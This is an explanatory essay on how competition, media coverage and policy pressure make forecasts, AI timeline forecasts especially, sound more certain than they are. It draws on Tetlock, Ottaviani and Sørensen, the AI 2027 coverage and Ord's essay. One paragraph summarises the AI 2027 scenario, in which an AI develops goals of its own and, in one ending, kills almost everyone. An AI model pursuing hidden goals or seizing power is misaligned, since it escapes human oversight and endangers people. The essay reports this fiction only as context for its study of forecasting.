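Forecasts can become overconfident even if audiences don't mind hearing a probability like "70%". Forecasters compete for attention, and one who exaggerates their confidence can often win it from a better-calibrated rival. Gaertig and Simmons point to research suggesting that advisors sometimes knowingly overstate their confidence because they believe it benefits them. Competition can make that belief correct, even when the audience cares only about accuracy.

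### Rewarding each day's winner

Suppose two forecasters predict one event a day, and each event has a 70% chance of happening. The honest forecaster says 70% every time, and an overconfident rival says 100%. Each day the audience gives its attention to whoever came closer, regardless of how sure either of them sounded. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Outcome | How often | Honest forecaster (70%) | Overconfident rival (100%) |
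|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| The event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Expected score | | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The rival wins on 70% of days but has the worse expected score because the rare misses are so large. An audience that only counts wins won't notice how large they are.

As the record gets longer, people who count daily wins become more sure of the wrong forecaster. After ten events, there is an 85% chance that the rival has won on most days, and also an 85% chance that the honest forecaster has the better average score. After a hundred events, both are almost certain.

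Forecasters who understand the audience will try to sound more confident than each other. A forecast of 71% beats a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. The best response to 71% is 72%, and so on until both forecasters say 100%. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of rivalry in 2007. In their model, as LeCompte summarises it, forecasters who want to beat their competitors rationally state extreme probabilities. Their public forecasts can be overprecise even when their private ones are well calibrated.

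Competition rewards overconfidence because of the way audiences pick winners, and some competitions pick them better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters on an index of accuracy. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 50 points, and someone with perfect foresight gets 100. "Superforecasters", people with a record of unusually good forecasts, typically score 68.9, and the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8. Even these scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

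### Advisers competing for customers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested experimentally whether competition makes people overstate their confidence. As Ariely (2009) describes in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Each adviser divided 100% probability among ten-pound ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, while a confident one might put 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges they applied to.

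The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Over eight rounds, the advisers made their answers more precise, but not more accurate. According to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a New Scientist report copied on Crossing Wall Street, this increase in precision disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser. Single advisers were still overconfident, and it still helped them sell, so competition added to existing overconfidence. A plausible reason is that an adviser competing with three others has to seem better than them, not just worth paying for.

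In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. In a third study, competition also drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others, even though this difference should have given buyers more reason to look at past results.

Free feedback worked better in Sah and colleagues' experiments, but each of their participants had only one advisor, who was always right or always wrong, while Radzevick and Moore's buyers had to compare four. When Sah and colleagues' participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, those who never did so moved about twice as far towards a confident advisor's answer as towards an unconfident one's (0.83 against 0.42, where 1 means adopting the answer completely). Those who gave up a ticket followed both about equally (0.67 and 0.68), but they may already have been more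 careful people, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

Radzevick and Moore's design probably exaggerates the appeal of confidence. Because the weights were hidden, buyers could judge advisers only by their confidence and past results, while people who follow AI forecasts can also read the arguments. The advisers' behaviour is more worrying, because they learned within eight rounds that confident advice sold better, without anyone telling them to exaggerate.

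### A prize for being uniquely right

Competition also distorts single-number forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest in which the forecaster closest to the outcome wins the prize. Its real-life examples include the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, in which the most accurate forecaster of the past six months typically gets a write-up. Readers remember who came first more easily than the size of anyone's error.

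In the model, all forecasters share some public information, which suggests a value μ. Each also has private evidence, which suggests a value *s*. An honest forecaster takes a weighted average:

honest forecast = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × μ, where *w* = τ / (τ + ν)

Here τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the public information. More precise private evidence gets more weight.

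In a contest, forecasters have to consider their chance of being right and also how many rivals will share the prize if they are. Most rivals stay fairly close to μ, because they all know the public information. A forecaster who moves slightly further from μ than honesty requires gives up almost no chance of being right, since a bell curve is nearly flat at its peak, but meets fewer rivals there. When everyone reasons this way, the weight on private evidence rises from *w* to

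*C* = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

For example, suppose public information suggests that the best AI model will score 50% on some test next year, and one forecaster's private evidence suggests 70%.

| Precision of the private evidence | Honest forecast | Contest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the public information's | 54.0% | 57.8% |
| Equal to it | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| Four times as high | 66.0% | 66.6% |

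In the model, the forecaster with the weakest evidence exaggerates most, almost doubling the distance between their forecast and the consensus. If the model applies to AI forecasting, exaggeration should distort predictions most on questions where individual forecasters know little that others don't.

In a contest, forecasters exaggerate in the direction their evidence points, whether toward fast or slow progress. This makes their disagreement look larger than it is.

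Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed, and whose public judges them on everything it can see afterwards. These forecasters are tempted to move toward the consensus instead. Someone with unusual evidence knows that the truth probably lies closer to the consensus than that evidence suggests, and so wants to appear to have had less unusual evidence. If the public took forecasts at face value, the forecaster in the middle row of the table would say 55%. If the public expects this shading, it can't be fooled, and forecasters end up being vague, saying only "high" or "low", for example. But forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate again, because well-informed people depart further from the consensus.

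Theory alone doesn't settle whether competition makes forecasts bolder. The evidence Ottaviani and Sørensen cite supports the contest model, because professional forecasters who predict unusually high or low values tend to err in the same direction. The model leaves out people who gain when others act on their forecasts, as the heads of AI companies may.

### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

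If 20 forecasters each declare that advanced AI will arrive in a different year from 2027 to 2046, and it does arrive in that period, one of them will be exactly right, even if they all drew their years at random. Journalists will want to know how that forecaster did it, and few people will remember the other 19.

A twenty-first forecaster who admitted to having no idea which year it would be, and gave each year a 5% chance, would finish second of the 21, behind only the winner. If we treat the forecasts as answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, one for each year, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.0475, compared with 0.10 for each loser and zero for the winner.

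The winner's success may still be some evidence of insight. If one of the 20 forecasters had real insight and a 30% chance of naming the right year, a correct prediction would raise a forecaster's probability of being that person from 5% to 30%, though luck would still be the more likely explanation.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one occurs.

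In a hypothetical market that crashes one year in 20, 50 careful and 50 reckless forecasters try to predict the crashes. Each careful forecaster predicts a crash in 20% of the years that have one and in 1% of the others. Each reckless forecaster predicts a crash every other year, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, about 10 careful forecasters and 25 reckless ones will have predicted it. Someone who picks at random from these 35 has a 71% chance of getting a reckless forecaster, although only half of the original 100 are reckless. Anyone who checked the 19 quiet years would find that each reckless forecaster had raised nine or ten false alarms, but people tend to look up old predictions only after a crash.

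Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economists closest to conventional wisdom on interest rates and inflation were the most accurate overall, and that the economist with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record.

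Interest rates rarely move far in a few months, so the consensus forecast is hard to beat. The result is a less reliable guide to fields where the consensus often errs in one direction. In those fields, a forecaster who repeatedly departs from the consensus in the same direction and keeps being right is probably not just lucky.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts for about 20 years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (A Medley of Potpourri, 2019), a copy of an Atlantic article, reports 284 experts and 82,361 probability estimates, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports some 28,000 predictions. The two totals are consistent if each prediction consisted of three estimates. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*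 that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same. When experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, according to *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton).

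The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had chosen hard, disputed questions, which made experts look worse than they are. His objection is a good reason not to conclude that expertise is useless, but it matters less for the study's comparisons between experts, which are the part relevant to competition.

Tetlock divided the experts by their style of thinking into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and often call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas and often say "however". Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. They were also more willing to learn from events, revising their beliefs by 59% of the amount they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

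The worst forecasts were of dramatic change. Tetlock reports in *The problem with punditry* that optimists gave rosy scenarios an average chance of 65%, but these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios an average chance of 70%, but these came true 12% of the time. If every forecast had matched those averages, the optimists' Brier score, where lower is better, would have been about 0.38 and the pessimists' about 0.44, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

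Hedgehogs nevertheless got more hits on Google. The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock as writing that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues" outside the limelight. According to the correlations reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who weighed both sides were less overconfident (0.37) and less prominent (0.28).

A correlation of 0.28 is modest. If balance and prominence both follow bell curves, about 59% of the experts in the more prominent half would come from the less balanced half and 41% from the more balanced half. If the two were unrelated, each share would be 50%.

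The correlation between fame and overconfidence also doesn't show that editors prefer overconfident experts. Tetlock thought that causation surely ran both ways, because overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. Fame could make people overconfident too. To isolate editors' preferences, researchers would have to know which experts were available and willing when an editor chose one, or send editors cautious and confident versions of the same forecast.

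Tetlock's volunteers were overconfident even though they were anonymous and had nothing to gain by bluffing in the study, which also counts against the idea that experts exaggerate to win attention. Public life seems to have promoted people who really were too sure, or made them that way. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, by Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, suggests one way people could become overconfident. When the researchers randomly paired people to work together, partners became more alike in how much they overrated themselves relative to others. The study measured overplacement rather than overprecision, but a similar process might affect forecasters who spend their time among confident colleagues.

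### What bold forecasters contribute

Hedgehogs have defenders, including Tetlock to some extent. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs had made many of the most far-sighted predictions, although their overall records were worse. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of one of his talks adds that the smartest foxes pick up ideas from many hedgehogs. Foxes might have fewer ideas to draw on if nobody pushed one idea as far as it would go. Kay (2016), in *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help*, likewise suggests that governments and businesses may have good reason to like hedgehogs' narratives.

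Ottaviani and Sørensen's model supports a stronger version of this defence. Suppose the best AI model will score 70% on the test, public information suggests 50%, and many forecasters each have independent private evidence as precise as the public information. Their private evidence averages 70%, but honest forecasters give half the weight to the public information, so their forecasts average only 60%. In a contest they give more weight to their private evidence, which makes individual forecasts less accurate but raises the average to 62.4%, closer to the true score.

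This works only if people average many forecasts and the forecasters' errors are independent. Someone who follows last year's winner gets a worse forecast without the benefit of averaging. If the forecasters have all read the same report, averaging can't remove the error they share.

The defence also applies to bold ideas more than to certainty. A forecaster can set out in detail how advanced AI might arrive by 2028 and give it a 15% chance. Critics can examine the same steps, and foxes can borrow the same ideas, just as they could if the forecaster had said 95%. The 95% version might attract more readers, and an argument needs readers to start a debate. But some of those extra readers will make plans based on the 95%.

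## How AI forecasts lose their uncertainty in the news

Forecasters can give a year less than even odds and still be reported as having predicted it. This happened to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, after he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. Premise 4 of the argument is that the media select confident forecasters over cautious ones. Journalists and headline writers can also make a cautious forecaster sound confident, and forecasters sometimes make that easy for them.

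### A most likely year

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Co-author Eli Lifland goes through the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI automates coding in early 2027, and each improvement then speeds up the next. Researchers find signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of people from the company and the government has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing. AI is far better than people at every intellectual task by December 2027, and it kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and manage to build AI that shares their goals.

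The story kept the 2027 date from its first draft. Lifland wrote that draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. The group defines AGI as AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team still saw 2027 as the most likely year, or close to it, but as with the invented forecaster, a long tail of later dates put their medians after their mode. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

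*AI 2027* presented its scenario as one of many possible futures, described predicting superhuman AI as an "impossible task", and explained that its uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. It included two endings partly out of concern that a single one would suggest more confidence than the team had. But Kokotajlo's median forecast, which was later than the scenario's timeline, was in a footnote.

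Other passages encouraged a firmer reading. The authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were making concrete predictions so that people could judge years later who was right. They also described AI's rise during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". This seems to refer to how long the rise takes, because they added that it could happen up to five times slower or faster. A journalist could easily have taken it to mean that 2027 was their median year.

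### The first reports

Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote one of the first articles, which The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence in the next two to three years, a range that included 2028. He was openly sceptical of some of their claims and quoted a critic who found the forecast unscientific. The least hedged statement about timing came from Kokotajlo, who predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His only hedge in that sentence was "or so", though he put more than half of his probability after 2027. Readers can't tell whether he also gave his median in the interview, but the sentence sounded sure without anyone simplifying it.

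In May, the same newspaper published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Early in the conversation, the forecaster, Kokotajlo, interrupted to say that the future was very hard to predict, that things could go faster or slower, and that his own guess was now "more like 2028". Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilization. The disclaimer stayed in the transcript, but the headline gave only the earlier year. Kokotajlo's revised guess was also a single year, with no range.

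### The January 2026 correction

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Several newspapers and websites then reported that a leading AI expert had postponed the end of humanity.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to articles in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and mentions The Washington Post. It sorts their mistakes into three kinds.

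**Treating 2027 as a confident prediction.** The group accuses The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that it had been confident an AI milestone would arrive in 2027. The clearest case is Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026), which said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence doesn't exist until December 2027, and people die in only one of the endings, in 2030. The mistake may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

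The accusation is less fair to The Guardian, whose article the Irish Examiner also ran, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. This wording is accurate but can still mislead. In ordinary speech, saying that something will "most likely" happen in 2027 means that it will probably happen then, whereas a forecaster's mode is only the year with the highest probability, which can be below 50%.

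The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared two different statistics: the old most likely year and a date from the new model, which the group had calculated by setting every input to its median value. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. Such comparisons can suggest a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. If one article gave the invented forecaster's mode, 2030, and a later one gave her median, 2033, she would seem to have moved her forecast back three years even though she hadn't changed her mind.

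The group called this mistake "wrong, but tricky" and accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

The new model's website showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default. The group says that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that these results were Kokotajlo's view. Sheridan seems to have made the same mistake, writing that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034, although the group didn't list Inc among the outlets that made this error. The website labelled the inputs as Lifland's, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Lifland told AXRP that this made sense because Kokotajlo was better known.

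The mix-up is visible in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The article quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, then described a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. Three years after 2027 is 2030, so readers could not reconcile the figures.

Where possible, the table compares estimates of the same kind. The new most likely year comes from the distribution Kokotajlo was publishing in March 2026, and the other new dates are from January.

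| What is compared | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence, as dated in The Independent | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But a reader would have thought the revision was at least twice as large as either author's. The Guardian and The Independent both quoted Kokotajlo's summary that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

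### Reporters, headline writers and forecasters

The January articles lost information at several stages. Reporters mixed up different statistics and different people. Headline writers then removed caveats that reporters had kept. The Guardian's headline announced a delay to AI's "possible destruction of humanity", but its article explained that the new forecast gave no date for that. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for humanity's end. Headlines like these matter most for people with a high need for closure, who give the headline extra weight when they later read the story.

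Small wording errors can also add years to a forecast. The Guardian wrote that in one ending AI kills everyone "by mid-2030", meaning the middle of that year. A similar story on TechCentral.ie gave the date as "the mid-2030s".

The forecasters had some responsibility too. They put one year in the title, left the medians out of the introduction and published many numbers for the same event. A reporter looking for the date of AGI could find a most likely year, a median and a model result based on median inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland also got different results from the model, and each had a personal forecast that differed from it. These distinctions are legitimate, but a reporter on a deadline needs to know which number to use. The group admitted that other people had also found it hard to follow how its views had changed.

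In its defence, the group had added its note about the mode to the introduction of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, and had also said there that the medians were later. The reporters who wrote about the scenario in January could have read the note.

The group listed only articles it considered wrong, so the correction can't show how often AI news contains such errors. It does show that forecasters can publish their uncertainty and still have it left out of news coverage. The Guardian's reporter evidently knew about the caveat, but the paper still ran the headline without it.

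### 2027 after all

The group's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI systems had improved at coding faster than the group expected. By July, the group estimated that progress was at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, in which the group felt somewhat more confident.

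The November update was a much bigger change. Every forecaster now expected that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

No newspaper editor wrote the headline of that update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It left out three things that Lifland and colleagues told readers who went on to the text:

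- The forecast for 2027 assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development.
- It relied heavily on METR's estimate of how fast one company, Anthropic, was making progress, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.
- The authors' methods disagreed. One gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while another pointed to mid-2028.

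The first omission is the most important. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance if nobody slows down, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to push the date past 2027. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so an event that is likely if nobody slows down is slightly less likely than not overall. The authors also used the update to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, so they were describing what would happen if people ignored their advice.

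In January, the group complained that journalists made 2027 sound like its original prediction. Ten months later, the words "After All" in its own headline suggested that it had predicted 2027, changed its mind and then returned to 2027.

Some news coverage was more cautious than the forecasters' headline. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) said that superhuman AI researchers "may" come next year, which is too weak for an event the forecasters considered likely. The article kept the condition about a slowdown. It also explained that METR's figure for recent progress, 1.9 times the earlier rate, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and that METR was guessing when it attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But the article's one-line summary wrongly said that the predicted date had moved forward by five months. Five months was how far AI's effect on research was ahead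 of the *AI 2027* story.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who thought the group was right to shorten its timelines, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, which is roughly what someone would conclude from reading only the headline.

### Reading only the headlines

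Roose's April 2025 headline included no date, so people who read only headlines would have learned the year first from the scenario's title and then from the interview in May.

| Date | Headline | What the forecasters believed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" | Median for AGI of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Median for AGI of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) or January 2035 (Lifland) |
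| November 2026 | "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 without a substantial slowdown; 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 |

This reader would think a group of experts had been sure about 2027, given up on it when progress was slow, and then become sure again. Depending on what the reader already believed, he or she might conclude that the experts had been right all along or that they had no idea what they were doing.

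The second column of the table exaggerates the group's confidence more than its changes of mind. Kokotajlo moved his median back by about two and a half years in nine months, then later reversed most of that change. The group went from feeling "somewhat more confident" in August to a drastic revision in November, so journalists didn't invent the shift. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but changes this large are also a reason to doubt how much any one of the forecasts was worth.

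The exaggerated confidence could still damage the forecasters' credibility. In the witness experiments, errors hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure. People who remember Kokotajlo as certain about 2027 may trust him less if the forecast is wrong, even though he said in May 2025 that he was not certain.

### Ord's case against single years

In March 2026, between the January articles and the November update, Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's own numbers to argue that nobody should sum up an AI timeline in one year. Forethought published the essay. At that time, Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI had these features:

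- The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of AGI by then was only 27%.
- The median was 2030.
- The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord argues that none of these years can represent the whole distribution. One is 2028, but Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably not have arrived by then. The median has a clearer meaning, but nothing special happens in that year, and almost everyone who heard "four years" would think of something like three to five years. They would miss both the 10% chance that AGI was at most a year away and the 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

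Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the forecaster's distribution and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when AGI will arrive. He concedes that this conclusion understates how much information the distribution contains, but considers it a much better summary than "four years".

A single date is also a bad basis for plans. Ord calculated that the distribution gave a 28% chance of AGI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

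Ord thinks other people should have wide distributions too, for two reasons. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that the experts outside it see things less clearly. Many of the experts also give wide ranges. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

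The second reason helps explain why the public debate looks so polarised. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty, both can be describing the same probability distribution. The first is talking about a serious possibility, and the second about where most of the probability lies. When news reports reduce each view to a single year, the two people seem to contradict each other.

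The first reason is weaker, because disagreement justifies a wide range only while the experts are about equally well informed, and new evidence can change that. In March, Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and in November he and his co-authors gave it 35–65% before 2028. If they are right about the evidence, a narrower range than Ord's has become reasonable. But their change of mind also supports Ord's practical advice. Someone who heard only "2030" in March and planned for that year would have been unprepared for the November forecast. Knowing the whole interval would have alerted them that AGI might come sooner.

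### What the year in the title achieved

A story has to set its events at particular times, but it has advantages over an abstract argument. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and that people are more likely to read it to the end. It also gives critics specific claims to dispute. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026 only because they had given numbers.

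According to Rodriguez, more than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. Lifland had expected far less attention. He also thinks many readers changed their views in the right direction, coming to believe that advanced AI *could* arrive quickly. A report with a wide range in its title, such as "AGI, Probably Between 2027 and 2050", would presumably have reached fewer of them. The experiments on stated uncertainty don't contradict this, because they mostly measured how people judged a forecast they had already been shown. Participants in the BBC News experiment, for example, had already opened the article.

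It is uncertain how much of the attention came from the year, because *AI 2027* also had an author with a record of good predictions, a dramatic plot, prominent early coverage and a popular blogger, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. Lifland said Alexander was probably a very large contributor to its success. He also said the title helped make people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. Lifland was also disappointed by how little good work other people had built on the scenario.

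Ord also expected that if 2027 passes without transformative AI, people who heard about the scenario as a sharp prediction might dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about the same risks. If the November update is right, that outcome is less likely, but the update also ties its authors to 2027 more closely than the original scenario did.

The need for attention is a reasonable defence of the title, but it doesn't explain why the introduction didn't include a sentence giving the authors' median forecasts. That sentence would hardly have driven away anyone who had already opened the page. The authors added it over seven months after publication, when most of the first million readers had presumably already visited.

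## Certainty and delay in AI policy

Premise 4 of the argument is that policymakers, like the media, select confident forecasters over cautious ones. Many policymakers' advisers believe this. Economists tell a story in which one of them gave President Lyndon B. Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that the evidence can't support. His leading example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how bills before the US Congress would affect the federal budget. Manski (2018) recounts in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that in March 2017, CBO and a congressional tax committee predicted that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The true figure would have depended on how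 states, insurers, employers, doctors and patients reacted. CBO wrote that its estimates were uncertain and aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but it gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had argued in 1996 that estimates of how tax changes affect revenue could often be doubled or halved and still be honest. Applied to the repeal estimate, that margin would run from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

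Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would give an 80% interval like the invented forecaster's. If Congress also needs a single number, CBO can choose one inside the interval by a fixed convention. CBO has moved some way towards this for the economy as a whole, and its outlook slides (CBO, 2026) include one on the uncertainty of its unemployment and inflation projections.

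### Whether policymakers insist on one number

The evidence that policymakers demand exact predictions is mostly anecdotal. When Manski presented early work on ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that consultants can't give clients a range because clients need a single number. In 2010, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased if CBO expressed uncertainty about how pending bills would affect the debt. Decades earlier, the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote that statistical agencies exaggerated the quality of their figures because they feared losing their funding.

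Except for the Johnson story, these are advisers' beliefs about their clients. Advisers who never offer a range can't find out whether a client would accept one.

There is little direct evidence on what legislators ask of AI experts. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about AI's future impact and regulation. But officials' expectations about AI don't show what kind of forecast they want, so premise 4 is plausible but poorly tested for policymakers.

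Manski rejects the idea that people are psychologically unable to cope with uncertainty. He notes that only 3–7% of people ever have generalised anxiety disorder, the condition clinicians associate with intolerance of uncertainty. This is a weak argument, because people can dislike uncertainty without having a disorder. Survey evidence supports his conclusion better, since Americans mostly said they wanted scientists to explain caveats.

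### Why a decision might need a single forecast

A better defence of exact predictions is that officials have to make decisions. A government either funds a retraining programme this year or doesn't, and a forecast of "some time between 2028 and 2055" doesn't settle that choice. Planning for one outcome is also much simpler than planning for many.

Manski works out when this simplification is reasonable. Suppose officials assume that one particular future will happen, and its actual probability is α. They score each plan from 0 to 1. If that future happens, the best plan scores *w*₁ and the next best *w*₂. The most they could gain on average by considering other futures as well is

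(1 − α) − α(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

This upper bound assumes that in every other future their plan would score 0 and some alternative would score 1. If the result is negative, or too small to justify the extra analysis, they may as well plan for the single future.

If *w*₁ = 0.8, *w*₂ = 0.5 and α is 90%, considering other futures would gain officials at most −0.17, so it can't help. But in Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, the most likely presidential term for the arrival of AGI had only a 35% chance. With α at 35%, officials could gain as much as 0.55, more than half the scale. The defence therefore works when one outcome is very likely, which isn't true of AI timelines.

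Single numbers are also useful when many people have to work from the same figure. Congress can't divide seats among the states using a range of populations, and a budget needs one estimate of revenue. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, CBO's growth forecast for 2026 to 2036 includes a productivity boost of 0.1 percentage points from AI. CBO had to enter some figure, since leaving AI out would have meant entering zero. Manski accepts such conventions but thinks agencies should explain how they chose the number and how far off it could be. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, instead models four scenarios for AI's effect on the federal budget.

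### Picking a convenient date, or waiting

Officials can misuse a range as easily as a single number. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes two policy mistakes he considers all too common.

One mistake is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date in the credible range is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

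The other option is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord thinks it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, when governments will have time only for hasty and blunt responses.

Suppose the invented forecaster gives her interval of 2028 to 2055 to a minister who would rather not spend money on AI. The minister can plan for 2055, or announce a review and wait for better evidence. Either way, the government does nothing for now, and the minister can defend this by quoting her accurately. An honest statement of uncertainty can therefore lead to inaction, just as a falsely confident prediction that AI won't arrive before 2050 would.

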